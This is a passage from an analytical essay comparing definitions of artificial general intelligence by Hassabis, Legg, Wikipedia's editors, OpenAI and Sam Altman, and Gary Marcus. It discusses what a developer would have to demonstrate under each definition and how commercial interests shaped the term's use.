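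The faculty of "generation" includes motor movements, although Morris and colleagues had excluded physical tasks from the definition in their earlier paper. Morris and Legg worked on both papers. How much lower a system without a body would score on this faculty depends on which tasks the testers choose.

### Hassabis's "all" and Legg's "minimal AGI"

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, has the most demanding definition in the company. In *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs*, an interview at Davos published by Kantrowitz (2026), he defined AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities humans have, "and I mean all". This includes the best that anyone has ever done. The system should be able to come up with a new theory of physics, as Einstein did, or a new genre of art, not just solve a hard equation. He also included physical intelligence, giving elite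 athletes as the example.

Kantrowitz suggested that many people would call such a system superintelligent. Hassabis disagreed, because individual humans have done each of these things, and kept "superintelligence" for abilities that no human brain could have, such as thinking in fourteen dimensions. The distinction is coherent, but it depends on treating humanity as a single person. Hassabis wants one system that could potentially match both Einstein in physics and Mozart in music, which no individual human has done.

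The comparison with the human brain does not justify requiring one machine to have the abilities of both Einstein and Mozart. The best defence of that requirement is that the standard concerns the brain's general design rather than any individual brain. Since that design produced both men, a comparable machine design should be able to produce both kinds of ability. That is reasonable to expect of a design, but two machines built on the same plan, one trained for physics and the other for music, would meet the standard, just as two different people did.

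*If your AGI definition excludes most humans it sucks* argues more bluntly that, because people are the standard example of general intelligence, a definition that nearly all of them fail cannot be a human-level one. This is a convincing point about the word "human-level", but it does not show that Hassabis's target is unimportant, since a machine that could produce new physics on demand would matter enormously whatever people called it.

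Hassabis has also proposed an "Einstein Test", which, according to Kanchwala (2026) in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, is to train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it can work out general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. The system could not have memorised the answer, provided the testers removed every later text, including misdated modern editions and commentaries. A failure would be hard to interpret, because far less text survives from before 1911 than a modern model normally learns from. A system could also conceivably pass while being very bad at everyday tasks such as arranging a meeting, so the test covers only the top of the human range. *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed* quotes him as also wanting "pretty consistent, robust behavior across the board for all cognitive tasks".

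At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Hassabis said that his definition of AGI "has never changed", as Asia Business Daily reported in *DeepMind CEO* (2026). The main part seems stable, but he does not always clearly include physical skill. He included it at Davos in January. In September, he, Legg and the Google executive James Manyika launched the DeepMind Institute, which publishes essays on AGI. Its opening essay defined AGI as a system that shows all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain, according to Constantin (2026) in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*. That wording does not obviously include physical skills such as sport. The institute's essays are also not Google's official view.

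Legg, DeepMind's chief AGI scientist, also has a much lower bar, which he sometimes calls "minimal AGI". He described it on a December 2025 episode of Google DeepMind: The Podcast, *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg*. According to StationLM's *Google DeepMind*, a page of quotations from the show, he defined it as an agent that can do at least "the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do". He had earlier given the Dwarkesh Podcast a similar definition, adding "possibly more".

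The word "typically" keeps the standard low, because most people can summarise a conversation, learn a board game and notice that a friend is upset, but few develop theories of gravity. Marcus objects that the typical person is too weak a standard for a machine. The phrase "kinds of cognitive things" is also vague about whether a few odd failures would matter, though its spirit is that the system should not fail at things most people find easy.

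Legg calls Hassabis's standard "full AGI", according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*. Full AGI covers the entire range of human cognition, including developing new scientific theories and composing symphonies, and Legg places superintelligence above it. This distinction would clear up a lot of confusion if his colleagues used it, but the institute's essay, which Legg co-wrote, uses plain "AGI" for the higher standard.

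### How far apart the bars are

| Definition or framework | Reference human | Task scope | Physical skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud | "A human being" | Any intellectual task | Not mentioned |
| Competent AGI, Morris and colleagues | Median adult with the skill | Most cognitive tasks | Not required |
| Exceptional AGI, Shah and colleagues | 99th percentile of adults with the skill | A wide range of non-physical tasks | Not required |
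| Burnell and colleagues | Adults with an upper secondary education | Ten faculties, no pass mark | Motor movements appear under "generation" |
| Legg's minimal AGI | Typical people | The kinds of cognitive things they do | Not required |
| Hassabis's AGI | The greatest achievers in each field | All cognitive capabilities | Required in January 2026 |

A system might handle all the mental tasks that an ordinary adult does, such as running a household budget, learning new software, giving decent advice and following the plot of a film. The same system might draft contracts worse than most lawyers and write code worse than most programmers. Legg could call this minimal AGI. It would not be Competent AGI if it also did worse than most skilled people on most other tasks, and Hassabis would not consider it AGI.

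Its developer might then improve it until it outperforms 99% of professionals at nearly every kind of desk work but still never produces an original scientific idea. The system would then fit the description in DeepMind's safety plan, but Hassabis still would not call it AGI.

Legg gave minimal AGI a 50% chance by 2028 and thought that full AGI would follow three to six years later. In September 2026 he still held to the 2028 estimate, according to 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times interview. So two people at DeepMind could agree completely about the technology and still differ by several years on when AGI will arrive, if one means minimal AGI and the other means full AGI.

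However, the definitions do not explain all of the disagreement. By October 2026, Hassabis expected AGI in two to three years, which would be 2028 or 2029. He therefore expects the harder milestone at about the time Legg gives even odds of reaching the easier one. Their dates seem to roughly agree only if the difference in definitions is ignored.

### Wikipedia's changing wording

Wikipedia's editors have also changed how capable an AI must be to count as AGI, and in a surprisingly short time. Copies of the article on other websites preserve some of its earlier openings. The dates below are when a copy existed, so the wording may be somewhat older.

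| Date of copy | Wording of the opening definition |
|---|---|
| July 2022 (archived Wikipedia page) | "understand or learn any intellectual task that a human being can" |
| April 2025 (AviationSafetyX Wiki) | "match or surpass human cognitive capabilities across most or all economically valuable cognitive tasks" |
| June 2026 (Surf Wiki) | "would match or surpass human capabilities across virtually all cognitive tasks" |
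| Later 2026 version | "matches or surpasses human capabilities across most or all cognitive tasks" |

Between 2022 and 2025 the editors changed the definition from what a system could learn to what it could do, so a system that could learn anything but could not yet do anything no longer qualified. They also took two ideas from OpenAI's charter, describing AGI as "highly autonomous" and counting only economically valuable tasks. This limit excluded tasks the 2022 version had covered, such as comforting a bereaved friend, unless someone was paid to do them.

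By June 2026, the definition no longer included either of OpenAI's ideas. An earlier version had required autonomy, but the June version stated that AGI need not be an autonomous agent and that a static model, such as a very capable language model, could qualify. The scope also changed from "most or all" to "virtually all" and back.

Wikipedia's editors did nothing wrong by changing the definition, since they follow sources that disagree. But the changes make "Wikipedia's definition" a poor basis for a contract or a bet unless the parties record which version they mean. A company whose system did most paid desk work on its own would have had a good case that it had built AGI under the 2025 wording, and a weaker one a year later.

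In the present wording, "most or all" sets a minimum rather than a range. Any system that can do all cognitive tasks can also do most of them, so "or all" doesn't change which systems qualify. The phrase is best understood as a report that some people require most tasks and others require all. A reader who wants to know whether a particular system is AGI has to choose between these requirements without guidance from the definition.

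"Matches or surpasses" also makes matching the minimum. Under this wording, a superintelligence counts as a type of AGI, which is how the article uses the terms. "Human capabilities" is ambiguous in the same way as Google Cloud's "a human being", because it could mean what typical people can do or everything that humans have ever done. Legg's minimal AGI and Hassabis's AGI both fit the definition.

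### Whether AGI would outdo the top AI researchers

Shortly after defining AGI, Wikipedia's article states that an AGI will be able to do AI research and development better than top AI researchers. It says most people therefore expect AGI to lead quickly to superintelligence through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Google Cloud also goes beyond human-level intelligence when it lists solving problems "currently beyond human capabilities" among the benefits of AGI.

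The claim about researchers does not follow from the definition. A system that matches people on most cognitive tasks may fail at some, and AI research could be one of them. Requiring all tasks would fix this, but a system could still match people without beating the best of them. A system exactly as good as the median professional in every field, including AI research, would meet the definition on the ordinary reading of "human capabilities", but half of all AI researchers would be better than it.

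Adding a premise about scale could repair the argument. Shah and colleagues point out that merely automating existing human abilities, and running them in much greater numbers and at higher speed, could produce results qualitatively beyond what people achieve. For example, a hundred thousand copies of a median researcher, running day and night, could well accomplish more than a company's ten best employees, even if no single copy was as good as any of the ten.

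How well this works depends on what limits AI research. If progress comes mostly from running and debugging many experiments, more workers should help a lot, at least until the company runs out of computing power. If it depends on a few people who are unusually good at choosing what to try, many median researchers may be a poor substitute for them. Shah and colleagues consider a runaway feedback loop plausible but not certain, which seems about right.

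The reverse inference is also doubtful, because AI might speed up AI research without being AGI. A system that was superb at programming and experimental design but very bad at social cognition would have a serious weakness in Burnell and colleagues' profile, but it could still do most of what an AI lab needs. People worried about recursive self-improvement would therefore do better to measure how well systems do AI research than to wait for someone to declare AGI.

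### What a developer would have to demonstrate

A developer that claims human-level AGI should state, before testing, which people it is comparing its system with and what score counts as success. Otherwise it can look at the results and then pick the comparison that makes the system look best, since the gap between skilled adults and the general population is wide enough to support almost any conclusion.

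The tasks have to be broad and at least partly unfamiliar. Since nobody can list everything a person can do, Morris and colleagues suggest a "living benchmark" to which testers keep adding new tasks. They also note that it is easier to show that a system is not AGI at some level than to show that it is. A critic only has to find things that people can typically do and the system cannot, while a developer has to let determined outsiders search for such failures until all they can find is too obscure to matter. There is no agreed rule for how long that search should last, but a week of testing by the company's own staff is not enough.

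People and machines should work under the same conditions. If the system can search the web, the human sample should be able to as well, unless the developer has a good reason to compare them differently. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, though they admit this is a little like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator. They also warn that the same system's results can vary widely when it repeats a task, so one successful attempt is much weaker evidence than twenty.

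Results for each kind of task matter more than a total score. A system that is very good at word problems but can't solve spatial puzzles can get the same overall reasoning score as a person who is middling at both, though only the person could be trusted to do both. The developer may be able to excuse the system's failure on spatial puzzles if the definition requires human-level performance on "most" tasks, but not if it says "any" or "all".

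Learning should be tested separately. Google Cloud includes it in its definition, Morris and colleagues treat it as a prerequisite for generality, and Burnell and colleagues list both learning and memory among their ten faculties. Hassabis saw a large gap in this area in January 2026, when he told Kantrowitz that general "means general learning" and that nobody had yet worked out how to make a model change lastingly through use. A developer would find it hard to justify leaving learning out by relying on Wikipedia's "most", because people who cannot retain anything new find most jobs impossible.

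The developer does not have to prove that the system resembles a brain, has experiences, or has been deployed. Of the definitions here, only the one Hassabis gave at Davos requires a robot body. His definition also requires a different kind of evidence, because no sample of ordinary tasks would show whether a system can originate a theory like general relativity. The developer would need to produce at least one such achievement and persuade experts that the idea came from the system and not its human users.

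Finally, somebody other than the developer should check the scores. The independent audit that Burnell and colleagues propose would make them more trustworthy, but it would not settle how high a score must be to count as AGI. At present, the companies that would gain or lose from an AGI announcement mostly set that threshold themselves.

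## Smarter than humans in the definitions of Sam Altman and OpenAI

OpenAI has published two definitions of AGI, and both require a machine to do better than people. Altman's February 2023 post defines AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". The company's 2018 charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Because Altman's definition is about ability and the charter's is about work, a system could meet one and fail the other. For example, a system that only answered questions might be generally smarter than humans but unable to run a shop for a week.

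### What "generally smarter than humans" could mean

In the phrase "generally smarter than humans", "generally" could mean "on average" or "at nearly everything", and "humans" could mean typical people, the best people or all people working together. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, complained to Information Age that "smarter" sounds intuitive "until you try to turn it into something scientifically measurable". Her criticism is fair, but it is still possible to separate the main readings and work out what an AI would have to do to meet each one.

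If "generally" means on average, a system can meet the definition while being much worse than a typical adult in some fields. Suppose testers score a system in ten fields, on a scale where a typical adult gets 100 in each. The system gets 200 in six fields and 40 in the other four. Its average is 136, so it qualifies, but it would fail Google Cloud's definition, which allows no exceptions. On this reading, "smarter than humans" can be an easier standard to meet than "human-level", although it sounds harder. The testers can also change the result by dividing up the fields differently. If they split mathematics into algebra, geometry and statistics, a system that is good at mathematics gets credit for it three times.

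Being smarter at nearly everything is much harder, because strengths no longer make up for weaknesses. How much harder depends on which humans the machine is compared with. Most adults have never studied law, Finnish or organic chemistry, so a machine that beat a typical adult at nearly everything might still be a poor lawyer. If it has to beat the best lawyer and the best chemist, AGI becomes almost the same as superintelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, which Time quotes, requires a superintelligence to outdo humans "greatly" in virtually every domain, and only the word "greatly" clearly separates the two. A machine could in principle be slightly better than the best human at everything, but its lead would probably grow quickly. Deep Blue won its 1997 chess match by a single point, and today no human has a realistic chance against a good chess program.

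The most demanding reading compares the machine with humanity's combined effort, in either quantity or quality. Altman has suggested that by the end of 2028 more of the world's intellectual capacity could be inside data centres than outside them, according to Tech Newsday's *Sam Altman says world “not prepared” as AGI feels close*. With enough copies running, that could come true without any machine being smarter than a typical person. A machine that solved problems that all of humanity, organised and well funded, could not solve would exceed humanity in the quality of its thinking.

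In a 2022 interview, Altman described AGI as the equivalent of a median human whom you could hire as a co-worker, and reserved the term superintelligence for something smarter than all of humanity put together. *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that he told the German newspaper Die Welt in 2025 that AI would start to feel like superintelligence once it made scientific discoveries "that humans cannot make on their own".

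The 2025 version is weaker than it looks. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, a famous result about colouring maps, by having a computer check more than a thousand cases, too many to realistically check by hand. Nobody thinks that computer was superintelligent, so "on their own" presumably means something like "without an AI that supplies the ideas". Even then, it is hard to show that people would never have reached a result without such an AI.

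The rest of the 2023 post best supports the reading that AGI is clearly better than an ordinary person at nearly all cognitive tasks but not necessarily better than the best people. OpenAI imagined everyone having help with "almost any cognitive task", which suggests breadth and not just a good average. It treated AGI that can speed up its own progress as a possible further development, and described the transition to "a world with superintelligence" as a future project. That transition would be almost over when it began if the first AGI already had to beat the best humans at nearly everything. However, the post also mentions a "misaligned superintelligent AGI", so OpenAI was apparently treating superintelligence as the upper end of AGI rather than something separate.

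Altman has not kept AGI and superintelligence separate since. When asked for a unifying theory of OpenAI's many deals in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay*, he began by saying that the company was trying to build "very capable AI, AGI, superintelligence". That may accurately describe what OpenAI wants, but it makes it harder to know which of the three the company would be announcing if it said it had succeeded.

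### The charter definition, phrase by phrase

OpenAI defined AGI in its charter between dashes, in the sentence that states its mission. The commitments that follow include a promise to help a safety-minded rival that was close to AGI. OpenAI did not define any of the words in the definition, so readers have to rely on their ordinary meaning.

"Highly autonomous" excludes a system that needs a person to break up the task and check each step. According to Tech Newsday, OpenAI aimed to have an AI assistant that could do research at the level of an intern by September 2026 and fully autonomously by March 2028. Only the later goal clearly fits the charter's phrase, because somebody else chooses an intern's project and catches the mistakes. Autonomy presumably does not require a system to choose its own goals, since most employees do not choose theirs.

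If "autonomous" describes how people use a system instead of what it can do, a developer could keep a system from being AGI by adding a button that a person has to press before each action. Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind avoided this problem by rating autonomy separately from capability. The charter definition makes more sense if "highly autonomous" means that the system could do the work unaided, whether or not anyone lets it.

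"Outperform" means doing better, so a system exactly as good as the average accountant would not meet the definition for accountancy. The word leaves open whether "better" refers to quality, speed or cost. An employer might replace a translator with software that costs a hundredth as much but is slightly worse, and so does not outperform the translator in the usual sense. The comparison also depends on whether the humans have AI to help them. This hardly came up in 2018, but many people now work with AI, and a system that beats an unaided programmer may not beat one who uses a similar system. In December 2025, Altman applied the harder comparison to superintelligence, suggesting that a superintelligent system would run a country, a large company or a scientific laboratory better than any person could, even a person with AI assistance.

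OpenAI's charter does not specify whether "most" means more than half of occupations, tasks, hours or wages. Altman told Die Welt he could easily imagine AI doing 30% to 40% of the tasks in today's economy in the not very distant future, which would be less than half. His forecast is also about what AI will actually do, which depends on laws, prices and habits, whereas the charter's definition is about how well the systems perform.

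The charter definition does not include the word "general", and it refers to "systems" in the plural. A thousand specialised programs, each for a different occupation, could together satisfy a literal reading of it, even though none of them could do another's job. Such a collection would be like MIRI's "Kludge AI", but with more capable parts. OpenAI surely did not mean that, since it was defining artificial *general* intelligence, but the economic effects would be much the same. If the definition is meant to identify when machines can do most of the work, a large enough collection of narrow programs should perhaps count.

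### Which work counts as economically valuable

On a plain reading, "economically valuable work" in OpenAI's charter includes physical work such as nursing, building and farming. Wikipedia's editors added "cognitive" when they later borrowed the phrase, but the charter has no such limit. This makes its definition much more demanding than people often assume. The economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman estimated in 2020 that people could do 37% of US jobs entirely from home, and that these jobs paid 46% of US wages. An AI without a body that did all of those jobs better than people would still fall short of "most", whether measured by jobs or by wages.

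An AI without robots would not fall far short of half of all work, measured by wages. Many of the remaining jobs include some desk work, such as a doctor's notes or a builder's estimates, and counting a little of this would bring the AI's share of wages above half. Its share of whole jobs would still be well below half. OpenAI could therefore reasonably claim to have met the definition without robots if it counted wages and divided jobs into tasks, but a critic who counted whole jobs could just as reasonably deny it.

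It is less clear whether the definition covers unpaid work. A man who looks after his own children does much the same thing as a nanny, and it would cost a lot to replace him, so in one sense his work is economically valuable. But most people who use the definition seem to have paid work in mind. It is odd for a definition of intelligence to depend on whether someone is paid for the same activity. Johnson raises a broader objection in Information Age, asking, "Why should economic value define the threshold for general intelligence in the first place?" She argues that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what societies choose to reward, and that the definition favours productivity over things like care and ethical judgement.

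This objection is hard to answer if the charter is meant to define *intelligence*. It is weaker against OpenAI's purpose, because the charter is about who benefits from AGI, and that question arises if a technology takes over most paid work, whether or not it is good at comforting people. Tech Trenches, a programmer's newsletter, argues that one could at least check the charter definition "because it pointed at payroll". Being checkable is the definition's main advantage over "generally smarter than humans".

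But the work people are paid to do changes over time. Most American workers were farmers in 1800, and fewer than 2% are now. A machine that "outperforms humans at most economically valuable work" would therefore need very different abilities depending on whether the definition meant the work of 1800 or the work people later moved on to. Similarly, once software can do a task for almost nothing, the task no longer pays well, and people look for paid work that the software cannot do. If the definition always referred to the current job market, AI systems might never meet it, however capable they became, because the most valuable work would tend to be whatever machines still did badly.

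In August 2025, Altman told CNBC that defining AGI as doing a significant amount of the world's work has a problem because the nature of work keeps changing. Tying the definition to the work of a particular year would avoid this. The natural choice is 2018, when OpenAI published its charter, but OpenAI did not specify a year. Newsio's *Sam Altman now says AGI, or human-level AI* (2025) is a copy of the CNBC report.

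AI and human performance may also be hard to compare in some work. Altman told Die Welt that people will always care about what other people are doing. TechRadar's *'Entirely automating everything is not the future we want'* takes its title from something he said in 2026. If theatregoers want to watch a human actor, a robot cannot give them that, however well it performs Hamlet. The word "most" allows for such jobs, but if many people moved into them, a definition based on the current job market would become harder to meet.

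### Altman's wording from 2022 to 2026

The median co-worker remark predates "generally smarter than humans" by some months. In the 2022 interview, Altman explained that such a system could do anything you would be happy for a remote colleague to do behind a computer, including learning to be a doctor or a good programmer. He used almost the same phrase in a September 2023 New York magazine profile. Half of humans are smarter than the median human, so Altman was using a lower standard in conversation than OpenAI used in writing. Unlike the charter, the remote-colleague standard also excludes physical work.

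By the end of 2024, Altman expected less from AGI. Heath's *Sam Altman lowers the bar for AGI* contrasts OpenAI's earlier promise that AGI could "elevate humanity" with Altman's new guess that it would arrive sooner than most people think and "matter much less". Strictly, this lowered the expected consequences and not the definition, but the two are related, since a system that exceeded humans at nearly everything would almost certainly matter. Altman described a long continuation from AGI to superintelligence, and he seems to have expected the dramatic effects to come with superintelligence instead.

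In January 2025, Altman wrote in a blog post called "Reflections" that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it", but he did not say which understanding he meant. He added that the company was beginning to aim beyond AGI, for "superintelligence in the true sense of the word". In a Bloomberg interview published at about the same time, he called AGI "a very sloppy term", as PYMNTS's *Sam Altman* reports. He preferred OpenAI's five levels, which run from chatbots to AI that can do the work of a whole organisation, and said that each of the five would count as AGI for some people. Two weeks later, Altman denied rumours that OpenAI had secretly achieved AGI, according to Nolan (2025), in *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations*.

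"Three Observations", a post from February 2025, has the most modest of Altman's written definitions. He called AGI a weakly defined term but said it generally meant a system that can tackle increasingly complex problems "at human level, in many fields". This only required the system to equal humans, whereas the 2023 definition required it to be smarter than them. "Many" is also weaker than "most", because many fields can still be fewer than half. In a footnote, Altman said he did not intend to alter or interpret the definitions in OpenAI's relationship with Microsoft.

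OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Altman told reporters that the model was generally intelligent but lacked something important, because it did not keep learning from what it encountered after release. Neither of OpenAI's written definitions mentions this ability, known as continual learning. In six months, Altman had gone from a definition that was easier to meet than the 2023 one to adding a requirement. Also in August, he told CNBC that AGI was "not a super useful term" because companies and people define it differently, according to Telecomlive's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman gets a rethink on the AI term*. *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley’s latest vibe shift* (Goldman, 2025) noted how quickly this followed the confidence of January.

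Altman kept using the term, though. In December 2025 he said on the Big Technology Podcast that AGI "went whooshing by" and that "we never defined that", remarks covered by Windows Central. OpenAI had defined it twice, so the charitable interpretation is that neither definition was precise enough to tell when AGI had arrived. In 2026 Altman told Forbes that "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it". A few days later he said he meant this as "a spiritual statement, not a literal one", and that AGI still needed many medium-sized breakthroughs, according to TechYes' *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI*.

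Altman made these statements more often in the summer of 2026. 龙 reports in *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*, a Chinese account of another podcast, that Altman considered AGI very close and thought GPT-5.6 was near the threshold. Fortune (2026) reports that in July he said "We are now, like, in the singularity", a term for the point at which AI progress becomes too fast to predict. In late August he told TIME that he expected OpenAI to have, by the end of the year, an internal system that he would call AGI.

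Days later, Altman dismissed the term more firmly. According to Information Age, he called AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term" in a podcast episode, for which Sources' *Trailer* gives a release date of 1 September. He said that declaring AGI would have no significance, but also that AGI was "sort of" here, or "close, at least". The day after the episode's release, he told Axios (2026) that models were "superhuman in many of their capabilities" and that inventing new things was "very AGI-like".

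OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and its president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to "the AGI era". The Next Web's *Altman sells startup optimism days after warning of ‘sobering’ AI* reports that within days Altman promised that Astra gave anyone who wanted a company "genius-level employees in every area of expertise". If that were literally true, Astra would far exceed the level of a median co-worker, which Altman had once equated with AGI.

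### Commercial interest or a term that wore out

One explanation is that Altman's bar for AGI moved with OpenAI's commercial interests. The term was useful to the company. In Bloomberg's *Sam Altman on ChatGPT’s First Two Years* (2025), Altman said that OpenAI's early recruiting pitch was "just come build AGI", and that it worked because the idea was so heretical that only original thinkers responded. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, agreed with Altman that AGI was an irrelevant marketing term but told Information Age that OpenAI needs to "achieve" it to keep raising money. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and ThePrint's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is slowing down* (2026) places the TIME interview in the run-up to that sale.

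The timing also seems to suggest a motive. OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments to Microsoft were once set to end when OpenAI reached AGI. Tech Trenches notes that the companies removed this condition on 27 April 2026, 129 days before Brockman welcomed the AGI era, but it does not treat this sequence as proof of a motive.

Before April 2026, reaching AGI would have freed OpenAI from some of its obligations to Microsoft, which gave the company an incentive to adopt a low standard for AGI and declare it met. Instead, Altman denied having built AGI in January 2025 and questioned the term's usefulness that August. He also did not gradually lower his standard as OpenAI grew richer. One of his lowest standards, the median co-worker, dates from 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

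A defender of the commercial explanation could reply that OpenAI wanted to excite investors while also avoiding a fight with Microsoft and not frightening the public. They could cite the footnote in "Three Observations", which shows that Altman was thinking about Microsoft when he chose his words. This reply is plausible, but it makes the explanation hard to test, because nearly any remark fits if excitement serves one interest and modesty serves another.

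The other explanation is that the term was always vague, but this only began to matter as systems improved. When the best AI could barely hold a conversation, it met no definition of AGI, so nobody needed to choose between them. Later systems were very good at some things and poor at others, so they might meet one definition but not another. According to The Decoder, Altman said that a decade earlier "a lot of people" would have taken GPT-4 or GPT-5 for AGI, whereas now they see "a nice little chatbot". Computer scientists call this shift in expectations the AI effect, the tendency to stop regarding something as intelligence once a machine can do it.

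This fits the timing of Altman's doubts fairly well, and people with no stake in OpenAI have reached similar conclusions. Johnson thinks there is no stable definition of AGI to judge Astra by, and Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, describes AGI as a technical term whose meaning has slipped.

The vagueness of "AGI" does not explain why Altman kept using the term when he considered it useless, or why OpenAI did not define it more precisely. The company could have clarified the charter definition by fixing a date, listing the occupations and saying how much counts as "most". Instead, Altman increasingly talked about superintelligence, which is no better defined. In *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, Siegler blames OpenAI for much of the confusion, which seems fair.

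The definitions probably diverged because they were vague, but commercial interest better explains why nobody at OpenAI fixed them. A company that can call AGI "close", "basically built" or "irrelevant", depending on the audience, has little reason to give up that freedom. The public record does not show whether Altman made these choices deliberately.

### What each wording would require of a developer

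| Wording | What the developer would have to build | What it would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Charter, 2018 | Systems that do most paid work unaided, probably including some physical work | Better results than the people in those jobs, across more than half of a fixed list |
| Median co-worker, 2022 | One agent that can do and learn ordinary computer work | Performance like that of an average new employee after similar training |
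| "Generally smarter than humans", 2023 | One system, or several, with better cognitive abilities than ordinary people in nearly every field | Higher scores than typical adults in nearly all fields, not just a higher average |
| "At human level, in many fields", 2025 | A system that handles complex problems in a wide range of fields | Parity with people in each field it claims |

Testing a system against the charter definition takes the most preparation. The developer would have to choose a list of occupations from a particular year, decide whether to weight them by hours or wages, and test whole projects instead of short exercises. Employers should judge the results without knowing which work came from a machine. The human workers should have the tools they normally use, which may now include AI. The developer would also have to count any time its own staff spent correcting the system, since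 a system that needs constant correction is not highly autonomous.

A median co-worker is much easier to test, because companies already know how to try out new staff. The developer could place the system in a few hundred ordinary remote jobs for three months, with the same instructions and access that a person would get, then ask the managers whether they wanted to keep it. The length of the trial matters because an employee who did excellent work one day but had forgotten everything by the next would not last. The system would not need to be brilliant, have a body or make discoveries.

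To show that a system is generally smarter than humans, a developer would have to commit to one reading of the phrase before testing. If it means smarter on average, the system could pass despite several serious weaknesses. On the reading that best fits the 2023 post, it would be a problem if ordinary people did better in even a few important fields. A system that outperformed the best humans, or humanity as a whole, would be at or near superintelligence, so calling it "AGI" would understate its abilities.

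The wording of "Three Observations" is the easiest to satisfy because the developer can choose the fields and "many" has no clear minimum. Altman's August 2025 remark would add a separate test of continual learning, with the system still running weeks after release. The forecast he gave TIME requires even less evidence than "Three Observations", because an internal system counts as soon as Altman is willing to call it AGI. To persuade anyone else that the system is AGI, OpenAI would have to let outside testers use it before release and tell them beforehand which definition it should meet.

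## Flexibility and reliability in Gary Marcus's definition

In *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider* (2022), an open letter written after Musk predicted AGI by 2029, Marcus defines AGI as intelligence that is "flexible and general", with "resourcefulness and reliability comparable to ...". His is the only one of the five definitions that mentions reliability. A bookkeeping system that did excellent work on most days but occasionally invented a payment could still be "generally smarter than humans", but it would probably not meet Marcus's definition.

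### The four properties

Marcus does not define the four words separately, but his examples make their meaning fairly clear.

Flexibility is the ability to cope when circumstances are unusual. A self-driving car may do very well in clear weather in Palo Alto but badly in snow, because its developers have plenty of data about common conditions and very little about rare ones. Shortly before Marcus wrote the letter, a Tesla that was driving itself to its owner hit a $3 million jet at a mostly empty airport. Nearly all human drivers would manage to avoid a jet, though few have practised doing so.

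Generality is the range of kinds of task that one system can do. Marcus quotes the psychologists Chaz Firestone and Brian Scholl, who argue that the mind has many parts and that seeing a colour works differently from planning a vacation. If so, success at one kind of task is weak evidence of success at another.

Resourcefulness means finding another way when the usual one isn't available. A good cook who can't find a rolling pin will use a wine bottle. Marcus thinks people can do this because they have many techniques for reasoning with incomplete information, whereas the AI of 2022 relied mostly on large amounts of data.

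In Marcus's definition, reliability includes knowing when to refuse. He wants an AGI to do what people ask, decline what it can't do, "and have the wisdom to know the difference". By this standard, a chatbot that responds that it has too little information about someone to write their biography is more reliable than one that invents details.

Read strictly, the phrase "comparable to (or beyond) human intelligence" in Marcus's definition applies only to resourcefulness and reliability, so the definition sets no level for flexibility or generality. It also doesn't specify which humans to use for comparison, and people expect very different error rates from an office clerk and an airline pilot.

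### The dispute with Shane Legg

According to Marcus, Legg said in 2022 that he was happy with this definition. A year later, Legg described AGI as performing better than a typical human on virtually all cognitive tasks. Marcus called this a subtle redefinition and compared it to lowering a basketball rim from ten feet to seven. He pointed out that ordinary people without training could not pass two of the five tests in his challenge to Musk, and that people in the field had generally thought his criteria reasonable.

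Legg had already replied to such criticism in his post, writing that if some people now wanted a bar that most humans would fail, this "just shows how much progress has been made".

Marcus is right that Legg's sentence leaves out reliability, but he exaggerates the difference between their definitions. He paraphrases Legg's standard as beating untrained people on "many tasks", whereas Legg wrote "virtually all". Virtually all tasks would include summarising a text without making things up, which Marcus listed among the tasks that people could do and machines could not. Taken literally, Legg's "better than typical human performance" is also no lower a standard than Marcus's "comparable to" human intelligence. Most of the difference comes from the tests Marcus attached to his definition, not from its wording.

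Marcus says nobody would buy a calculator that was merely better than the average human, which is a higher standard than his definition sets. People are bad at multiplying long numbers, so a machine only as reliable as people could be bad at it too. Marcus still insists that no AGI "worth its salt" would fail at arithmetic. The best way to reconcile the two is to compare the machine with people who have their usual tools, since an accountant with a spreadsheet rarely gets a sum wrong.

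Critics can also object that Marcus's bar is vague or keeps rising. He partly concedes the vagueness, since he told Musk that "AGI" was too vague a term for a bet and therefore proposed tests. He later co-signed *A Definition of AGI*, which has a numerical score.

The complaint about a rising bar is partly true. Under the 2022 challenge, Musk would have won if a system passed three tests that ordinary people can pass. Marcus's 2024 bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, requires success at eight of ten tasks, only four of which an ordinary adult might be expected to manage. In Marcus's defence, the later list deliberately mixes criteria for AGI with criteria for matching leading humans. He and Brundage also call eight successes "strong evidence" of generality, not the minimum for it, though this means that AI could fall short of eight and still be AGI.

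### How errors add up

Suppose a job has 50 steps, such as booking a complicated trip, and one wrong step ruins it. If the steps are independent and nobody corrects mistakes, the chance of success is the success rate per step raised to the power of 50. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time would complete the job correctly about 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰), while a system with a 99.9% success rate per step would do so about 95% of the time. The two systems would look almost the same in a short test of single steps.

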